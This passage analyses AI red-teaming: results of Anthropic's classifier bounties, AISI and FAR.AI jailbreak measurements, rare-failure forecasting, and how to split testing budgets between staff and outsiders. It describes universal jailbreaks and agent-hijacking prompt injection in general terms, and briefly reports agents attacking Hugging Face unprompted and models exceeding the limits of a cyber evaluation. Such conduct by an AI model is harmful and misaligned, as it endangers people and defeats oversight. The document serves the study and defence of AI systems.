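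Anthropic first tested a prototype in a closed bounty. Anthropic received 800 applications, invited 405 people and classed 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

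The testers sent in 113 reports, of which nine answered more than six of the ten questions and none answered all ten. When Sharma and colleagues required answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, no report answered more than five questions, and no tester answered more than six across all their reports. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the grading more than in the classifiers. One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug in the software around the classifiers.

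In February 2025 Anthropic put a protected version of Claude online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post accompanying the paper, gives the results.

| | Closed bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
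| Feedback to testers | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | Automatic grading |
| Participants who got every question answered | 0 | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |
| Paid out | $95,000 | $55,000 |

Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours spent on the closed bounty from usage logs and testers' reports, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic usually quotes "over 3,000 hours", which is close to the bottom of that range. Payments averaged about $20 an hour in the closed bounty and $15 in the demonstration. Most participants in the demonstration earned nothing, so the developer got much of the searching for free, as with the browser bounties.

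Nobody passed all eight levels of the demonstration in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. If it had closed the demonstration after five days, or roughly 2,600 hours of participants' combined effort at an even pace, it would have reported no successes.

The difference between no universal jailbreaks and one could easily be chance. Taking both exercises together, people found one in about 8,400 hours. At that rate, a bounty of 4,720 hours would find none 57% of the time. The two exercises also differed in ways that would have favoured the public:

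- The prototype was extremely strict and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website. The demonstration covered chemical weapons, the subject of Anthropic's updated classifiers, so it probably used that much more lenient version, which refused only 0.38% more of ordinary traffic than Claude did without classifiers.
- Participants in the demonstration could check their answers with an automatic grader. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they were any good.
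- Almost twice as many people took part, which matters if each of them brings a different approach.

Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the week. In normal operation, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and updated the classifiers once someone bypassed them. A real attacker would therefore probably take longer than the demonstration's participants to succeed against a system its developer was monitoring.

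Anthropic had run automated tests of the updated classifiers with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective known attacks. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time against Claude with classifiers. Sharma and colleagues found that no single method in their automated tests got all ten questions answered. These tests included some new kinds of attack, but none of the attacks could adapt to what the classifiers did, as a person can over several days.

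### Four systems and 1.7 million attempts

Anthropic continued testing after the demonstration, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems. The first has the 2025 design, with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The second replaces both with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. The third adds a preliminary classifier, which needs less computation, to screen all conversations and pass only the suspicious ones to the main classifier. In the fourth, the production system, the preliminary screening uses calculations that Claude already makes while writing, so it adds almost no computation.

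Testers again had to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Attacks that got all eight answered | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
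|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The test in the first row used the same basic design as the closed bounty, but this time testers found four attacks that got every question answered, after an average of 27 hours' work by their own estimates. The main difference is probably strictness, since this version refused fewer than one in a thousand ordinary requests, while the prototype in the closed bounty refused nearly half. A developer can get a clean test result by blocking much of what its customers want, but that result is a poor guide to the security of the version customers will use.

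The three newer systems seem more robust than the 2025 design. Testers found eight high-risk vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts on the newer systems, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the 2025 design. If all four systems were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the newer ones would happen by chance a little over 4% of the time.

The evidence that the production system is the best of them is much weaker, because it rests on a single vulnerability. Of the 14 found in the 2025 design and the production system together, only one was in the production system. Even if the two were equally robust, there would be about a 15% chance of finding one or none there. The difference between the production system and the two-stage system is well within chance. The production system does clearly provide similar protection at about an eighth of the cost. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional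 Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1% of the cost of running the model, down from 23.7% for the first generation.

Counting per attempt is also flawed, because a tester who automates more of the work makes more attempts per hour, which lowers the rate per attempt even if the system is no harder to break. The production system's testers made 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, almost two a minute, so software presumably sent many of them. Total hours would be a useful check, but Cunningham and colleagues give them only for the production system, and they don't give the number of testers for any of the four.

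For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. The sample questions and the higher reward should have helped the testers, though the new questions may not have. Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions, so testers may have reported fewer of the partial successes that count as high-risk vulnerabilities.

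The two-stage system shows most clearly how much the results of a search for flaws depend on who is searching. Its bounty ended without a universal jailbreak after 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Similarly, in fuzzing, a new method can quickly find flaws that millions of earlier inputs missed. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart CAISI, and the research organisation FAR.AI for outside testing of various versions. They don't say how long each group spent or which of them broke the two-stage system.

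When Anthropic described the production system in January 2026, no universal jailbreak for it was known. The following month AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks "against the best defended systems". The 1,736 hours of testing were mostly human effort, so they are weak evidence of how the production system would hold up against such a technique.

A successful jailbreak can be less useful than it looks, just as a browser bug rated high may not be enough for an attack. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of very difficult science questions while applying two of the attacks that had worked against the 2025 design. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and 49% under the other, so an attacker who gets past the classifiers this way receives less accurate answers. But the difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because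 it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI, a British government body, tests the safeguards of several companies, so it can compare developers in a way that no company's own bounty can. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI staff found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested.

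AISI tested whether two leading systems, released six months apart, could be made to help with biological weapons. An expert broke the first in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI attributes the roughly fortyfold increase in time to extra layers of defence and to developers' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly.

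This is the closest AI equivalent to the rising cost of iPhone attacks, and AISI measured it directly instead of relying on advertised prices. But the measurement compares only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, contrasts five hours for a biological misuse jailbreak with ten minutes for other harmful content. AISI also found that some models answered certain forbidden requests without a jailbreak. An average for a developer hides these differences, and attackers can target the weakest areas.

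AISI's seven hours is the time an expert took to succeed, while Anthropic's thousands of hours is a bounty total that includes everyone who tried and failed. The successful attacks on Anthropic's 2025 design took about 27 hours each. A developer that reports thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak has therefore not shown that one skilled person would need that long to find one.

AISI's newest measurement is of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious request about cyberattacks that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including requests that required the model to act over many steps. The second system in the earlier comparison took slightly longer to jailbreak, but that test used a different kind of request, so comparing the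 two times can't show whether safeguards have stopped improving.

OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. AISI couldn't check how well the final version worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. Retraining a model or a classifier to stop one jailbreak can change its response to many other prompts, for better or worse, so a developer has to repeat earlier tests to know whether the results still hold. A software patch, by contrast, usually removes one known flaw and leaves the rest of the program unchanged, so earlier counts of flaws still apply to most of the code.

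Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, cheaply remove its trained refusals, and switch off any monitoring. The developer can't recall copies that are already in circulation. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its post *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack it ran, and that it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Attacks succeeded against xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimated costs differed by a factor of more than 100, which implies about $140 or less for the weakest model.

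FAR.AI's search found nothing up to $14,000, so the true cost could be slightly or vastly higher. Even ten times that amount would be far below the millions of dollars that brokers advertise for a zero-click attack on an iPhone. The differences between models are more reliable, because the same testers attacked all four. FAR.AI had previously tested safeguards for Anthropic, one of the companies it was ranking.

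AISI found that the effort developers put into building and testing defences largely determines how strong those defences are. If so, work before release makes later attacks harder. The evidence is observational, since nobody has released the same model with and without the extra work. But the most obvious alternative explanation, that newer models resist attacks because they are more intelligent, fits AISI's data poorly.

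Those data come from a public competition to attack AI agents, models that can act for a user, for example by looking up records or sending messages. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how people from around the world competed for money on the online platform Gray Swan Arena to make agents break their rules under realistic conditions. In one successful attack, a participant got an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records.

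AISI ran a selection of attacks from the competition on every model and compared each model's rate of successful attacks with its score on a test of scientific knowledge. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Because every model faced the same attacks, differences in how people searched for attacks don't affect the comparison, as they do in the bounty figures. However, a fixed set of attacks favours a model whose developer has already trained it against them, and a person attacking that model would try something else.

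### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Developers also need to know how often a model will fail with people who aren't attacking it. This is hard to measure because a popular model answers far more queries than anyone can test. As in fuzzing, if a failure has probability p on each query, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each query, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has a 99% chance of missing it. Over 100 million user queries, it should happen about 100 times. The developer would need around three million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

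If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about three in 10,000. The model could still fail about 30,000 times in 100 million queries.

Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from a much smaller test. They use the fact that some queries are far more likely than others to cause a failure:

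1. The developer collects a set of test queries that resemble what users will ask.
2. For each query, it estimates the elicitation probability, the chance that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it might write next, so the developer can calculate the chance of a particular answer even when it is far too small to observe.
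3. It takes the queries with the highest probabilities and fits an extreme-value distribution to them. Such distributions describe how the largest value in a sample tends to grow as the sample gets bigger, and engineers use them to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.
4. It extends the fitted curve to the number of queries it expects after release.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance of seeing a new behaviour is zero if no behaviour has been seen exactly once, but this method can produce a forecast even when the failure has never happened.

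Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million, and the tenth riskiest has 10⁻¹⁶. The tenth riskiest of 1,000 queries is roughly as risky as the developer would expect the riskiest of 100 to be. So testing ten times as many queries halves the exponent of the highest failure probability, from −16 to −8. Extreme-value theory allows this pattern, among others. If it continues, the forecast is as follows.

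| Number of queries | Failure probability of the riskiest one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻¹⁶ | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

In the test, the failure looked practically impossible. Among a million queries, at least one would probably carry a 10% chance of it.

The forecast in this example is also sensitive to the test results. If the riskiest of the 1,000 test queries had a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 10⁻⁸, the forecast for a million queries would be about 0.4% instead of 10%. A real application would fit more than two points, but the effect of any error in the slope would still grow with the distance of the extrapolation. Jones and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates and checking how well each curve fits. They also suggest updating the forecast as real queries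 come in, which would shorten the extrapolation.

The forecast also depends on the test queries resembling later ones. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries are representative for many kinds of risk, and suggest drawing the test queries from earlier usage or a small trial release. This is reasonable for ordinary users, whose questions probably change slowly, but much less so for attackers, who deliberately write prompts unlike any the developer has seen.

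A developer can instead search for the prompts most likely to cause a failure, as red-teamers do. Jones and colleagues point out that this search may find failures so rare that no user would ever encounter them, and may miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. Forecasting from typical queries estimates how often a model will fail in ordinary use, while red-teaming gives some idea of how much effort an attacker would need.

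## How to divide an AI red-teaming budget

The history of software security suggests giving outsiders a substantial share of an AI red-teaming budget. A developer's own staff can start searching for failures while the model is still in training, but most outsiders can attack it only after release. The right share for outsiders depends mainly on how much more harm the developer avoids by finding a failure before release than after it. If the difference is large, it is often best to bring outsiders in before release.

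### How well the software lessons carry over

The argument from software to AI budgets has four premises:

1. Heavy testing before release leaves failures behind.
2. Any single method of testing finds fewer new failures per dollar the longer it runs.
3. Different searchers find different failures.
4. A failure that somebody finds after release has already put people at risk.

If testing leaves some failures unfound, the same testers find fewer new failures as they continue, and different testers find different failures, then a developer that spends its whole red-teaming budget on its own staff will miss failures that outsiders could find cheaply. But failures that remain at release can harm people, which is a reason to spend more on staff, who can search before anyone else has access to the model.

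The evidence that failures remain is strong. AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested up to October 2025, and members of the public found one for Anthropic's classifiers within a week.

Böhme and Falk's exponential-cost law describes how returns fall in fuzzing, but AI red-teaming has no comparable measurements, so the evidence for falling returns there is much weaker. In Anthropic's public demonstration, everyone who passed all the levels did so in the last two days, so returns rose for a while, probably because participants built on partial successes. Automated tests that draw prompts from a fixed generator should follow the fuzzing pattern more closely, while people who learn as they go may keep finding failures for longer.

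Outside experts broke an Anthropic system that had withstood a bug bounty. This suggests that different searchers find different vulnerabilities, although the experts may just have been more skilled or worked harder. A better test would have two teams search the same model independently and compare what they find. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models, which is a cheap way to have a different team search a model.

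A vulnerability found after release has put people at risk, but the harm varies a lot, and a jailbreak did no harm if nobody used it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can update it for every user at once, whereas many phone owners never get the latest fixes. Late discoveries are therefore probably less harmful for hosted models than for phones. They are more harmful for open-weight models, which the developer can't recall.

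### Spending until the last dollar buys the same everywhere

The developer should divide its budget so that the last dollar spent on each kind of testing avoids the same amount of harm. If a dollar avoids more harm in a bounty than in internal testing, moving it to the bounty reduces total harm at no extra cost. For each kind of testing,

harm avoided by the last dollar = new failures found per dollar × harm avoided per failure

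Suppose each doubling of internal effort uncovers ten more vulnerabilities. Going from four units of effort to eight would then uncover 2.5 vulnerabilities per added unit. The first four units spent on a bounty would uncover five per unit, twice as many. The extra internal testing is the better choice only if finding a vulnerability before release prevents more than twice as much harm as finding one afterwards.

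| Increase in internal effort | Extra finds | Finds per unit | Value an early find needs to match the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 units | 10 | 10 | 0.5 times a late find |
| 2 to 4 units | 10 | 5 | 1 times |
| 4 to 8 units | 10 | 2.5 | 2 times |
| 8 to 16 units | 10 | 1.25 | 4 times |
| 16 to 32 units | 10 | 0.625 | 8 times |

Each time internal effort doubles, an early find must be worth twice as much relative to a late one to justify more internal testing. If early and late finds are worth the same, the developer should stop internal testing at about four units and spend any further money on the bounty. If an early find is worth eight times as much, the developer should continue internal testing to about 32 units.

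The bounty's returns will fall too. Suppose its first four units yield five finds each and its next four yield only three each. Further internal testing yields 2.5 finds per unit, and if an early find is worth 1.5 times a late one, those are worth 3.75 late finds. A developer that has allocated four units to internal testing and has eight left should put four into the bounty and the other four into internal testing, because 3.75 is less than five but more than three.

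The cost of a bounty includes the staff time spent checking reports, most of which may be wrong. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI's bounty for software flaws now pays a 15% bonus for a reproducible demonstration, which shifts some of the checking to the person reporting the flaw.

Counting the flaws found works well for failures in ordinary use, where each fix spares some users harm. It works less well for jailbreaks, because an attacker needs only one. If a model has ten universal jailbreaks that are equally easy to find, fixing five doubles the time an attacker needs to find one, and fixing nine multiplies it by ten. The ninth fix adds five times as much time as the first five combined. A developer that can afford to fix only a few may therefore do better by spending the money on monitoring.

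### How much more an early find is worth

A simple model gives a rough value for an early find. Assume that a failure does the same harm every day and that, if nobody found it, it would last as long as the model stays in use. Finding it before release avoids all that harm. Finding it later avoids only the harm that would have come after the fix, so

value of an early find relative to a late one = L / (L − E)

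L is the number of days the model is in use, and E is the number of days from release until the fix. If a model is in use for 300 days, outsiders find a failure after 60 and the developer takes another 15 to fix it, then E is 75 and the ratio L/(L − E) is 300/225, or 1.33. In the example above, the bounty's first four units would still be a better purchase than doubling internal effort from four units to eight. Internal testing would be the better purchase only if failures typically went unfixed for more than half the model's life.

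Several things change this ratio:

- **Open weights.** A later fix does nothing for people who keep using the old copies, so the ratio can become almost unlimited. A bounty after release mainly helps the developer's next model.
- **Severity.** Some harm can't be undone, such as the release of working instructions for a weapon. If attackers would do three-quarters of the damage before the fix, a late find avoids only a quarter of it and the ratio rises to 4.
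- **Speed of repair.** If the fix in the example took 90 days instead of 15, the ratio would rise from 1.33 to 2.
- **Monitoring.** Watching for misuse can reveal a failure sooner. Cutting the exposure from 75 days to 37.5 lowers the ratio to 1.14. If monitoring also stops some attacks outright, every find becomes less valuable, whether early or late.
- **Staged access.** If only 5% of users have the model for the first 60 days, those days count as three, and the ratio falls to 1.08.

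Inviting outsiders to test before release brings in different methods at a time when finds are worth more, but usually fewer people can take part. If secrecy reduces the yield from five finds per unit of budget to three, an early bounty is better than a later public one only when an early find is worth more than 1.67 times as much as a later one. By this estimate, a developer should test a hosted model with mild failures mostly in public, and a dangerous or open-weight model mostly with invited outsiders before release.

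Some developers already use outside testers before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers it had not yet released.

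Early access is less useful if the developer then keeps changing the system. AISI, for example, couldn't verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI says its own campaigns with outside red-teamers confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. Transformer objects that the public has only OpenAI's word for this. A developer that wants an independent check should leave time for outsiders to test the version it will release.

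### Estimating how many failures remain

As with software, a developer can estimate how many failures remain in a model from the overlap between two teams' finds. Suppose internal testers find 80 failures, outsiders find 50, and 20 are on both lists. Outsiders found a quarter of the internal team's failures, so the estimated total is

80 × 50 / 20 = 200

Together, the two teams have found 80 + 50 − 20 = 110 failures, which leaves 90 undiscovered. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance makes the total of 200 uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 140 to 250.

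Failures that both teams find easily can make this estimate far too low. Suppose there are really 400 failures, 100 easy and 300 hard.

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Internal team finds | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Outsiders find | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Expected on both lists | 17.5 | 1.5 | 19 |

These lists look almost the same as before, and the formula gives a total of about 210. The developer would think about 100 failures were left when nearly 290 were. The formula also can't count failures that neither team could find.

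The estimate can instead be too high if the teams specialise. If staff mostly test conversations and outsiders mostly test agents, their lists will hardly overlap even when few failures remain. The estimate also depends on what counts as one failure. Two prompts in different languages may use the same trick, and counting them as separate failures reduces the overlap and raises the estimate.

The overlap also shows how much a bounty adds. In the example, 30 of the 50 failures that outsiders found were new to the developer. If the bounty costs $10,000 per failure found, each new one costs about $16,700. The developer should use that higher figure when comparing the bounty with internal testing.

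To measure properly how many failures both the developer and outside testers find, the developer has to keep its own list secret and leave those failures unfixed until the outsiders finish. This is easy before release, when the delay harms nobody, but after release it would mean knowingly leaving users exposed.

### What the AI bounties pay for

AI companies' bounties differ more in what they cover than in what they pay. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten of its biological and chemical questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top reward but required answers to only five questions. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. Participants must still apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

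Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of biological questions. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives accepted participants free access to its latest model with the current classifiers, so most of this searching happens after release. Participants need Anthropic's permission to disclose a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

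Google opened a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025. The bounty covers data theft and harmful actions by AI systems, among other flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Jailbreaks and alignment problems don't qualify. Google still wants people to report them but doesn't think a bounty is the right way to deal with them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

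OpenAI made a similar distinction in March 2026, when it announced a public bounty for safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty covers attacks in which an attacker's text hijacks somebody's agent, if the attack works at least half the time, but it excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standing rewards for universal jailbreaks are therefore open only to people they have accepted. This restriction limits access to dangerous material, but it gives up much of a bounty's main advantage, the number of different people who take part.

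Public contests make up for some of this. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies. Such a contest could also show which attacks work on several companies' models, which a single company's bounty isn't set up to measure.

OpenAI's largest rewards are for ordinary software flaws. In November 2026 it raised the maximum to about $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). That is more than three times its reward for a universal jailbreak on biological questions. The gap may also reflect what other buyers would pay for software flaws, so it doesn't show that OpenAI considers them more harmful.

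OpenAI also searches for software flaws internally. TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* reports that OpenAI once asked a quarter of its developers to set aside time to find and fix security weaknesses. It has now brought in researchers from the security company Cathedral Systems to search alongside its staff.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that these evaluators should check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He was responding partly to an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made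 a similar promise.

By mid-October, six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had office space at Anthropic and access to its internal systems, but not to customer data or the design of Anthropic's models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. METR has the highest. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the lowest level and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

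OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last only six weeks. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

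Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, objected that only two of the four seem able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

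Embedded evaluators can examine training records and unreleased models, which participants in a public bounty never see. This lets them catch failures early and find some kinds that prompts alone wouldn't reveal. But a team of six brings far fewer approaches than the hundreds of people in a large bounty, so it is a poor replacement for a bounty.

The largest published budget is for this kind of work. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. For Anthropic, that averages at least $200 million a year, enough to pay its maximum jailbreak reward about 5,700 times. Google had paid just over $430,000 in bounties for flaws in its AI products by October 2025. Anthropic's $1 billion also covers evaluations other than red-teaming, and Google's figure excludes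 staff costs, so their red-teaming budgets probably differ by less than these figures do.

### Arguments over who should test

Microsoft's experience is a good argument for a strong internal team. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how Microsoft's red team imitates real attacks on whole products instead of testing only the model. Staff can do this well because they know how the product works and can see it before release. Three of the paper's eight lessons are that automation helps testers cover more risks, that human judgment remains crucial, and that the work of securing an AI system is never complete.

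One objection to red-teaming by employees is that they share their company's assumptions and have an interest in a smooth launch. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively behind closed doors, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". They are criticizing vague claims, and outside red-teaming can be just as vague. Companies would answer part of this criticism by publishing how many people searched, for how long and with what access.

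*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) makes a broader case for outsiders, calling for standard reports for AI flaws, legal protection for people who look for them in good faith, and a system for passing reports to everyone affected. It argues that reports should be shared because many jailbreaks also work on other companies' models. A developer that considers only its own users will spend too little on finding such flaws, because part of the benefit goes to its competitors' users.

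Critics reply that open reporting would bring developers too many false or trivial reports, and that publishing a jailbreak helps attackers. Both problems are real, and software bounties have already been flooded with AI-written reports. A developer could reduce these problems by requiring a reproducible test and by telling other developers about a flaw before the public. Current programmes are much more closed than these precautions would require. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises OpenAI for not publishing which reports it accepts or why. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much the bounties add to internal testing.

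OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments "protect against blind spots". The dispute over these assessments is mostly about control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators from working at two companies at once. This would protect secrets but make it harder for evaluators to apply what they learn about one company's failures to another's models.

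People also disagree about how outside evaluators should be paid. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with AI companies and that their pay should never depend on their findings. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work directly, though it says the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund. METR takes no money from AI companies. An evaluator that needs the developer's next contract has a reason to report fewer failures, and underreporting would also make outside testing look less productive than it is.

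Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from test results beyond the specific settings of the test. If he is right, developers should spend more of the budget on monitoring and fast repair, which deal with failures as they occur in real use. That wouldn't work for open-weight models or for harm that can't be undone, where testing before release remains the main protection.

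Outside testing can also create risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a cyber evaluation. Such tests sometimes run with weaker safeguards to measure what a model can do, so their budget should include the cost of containing the model.
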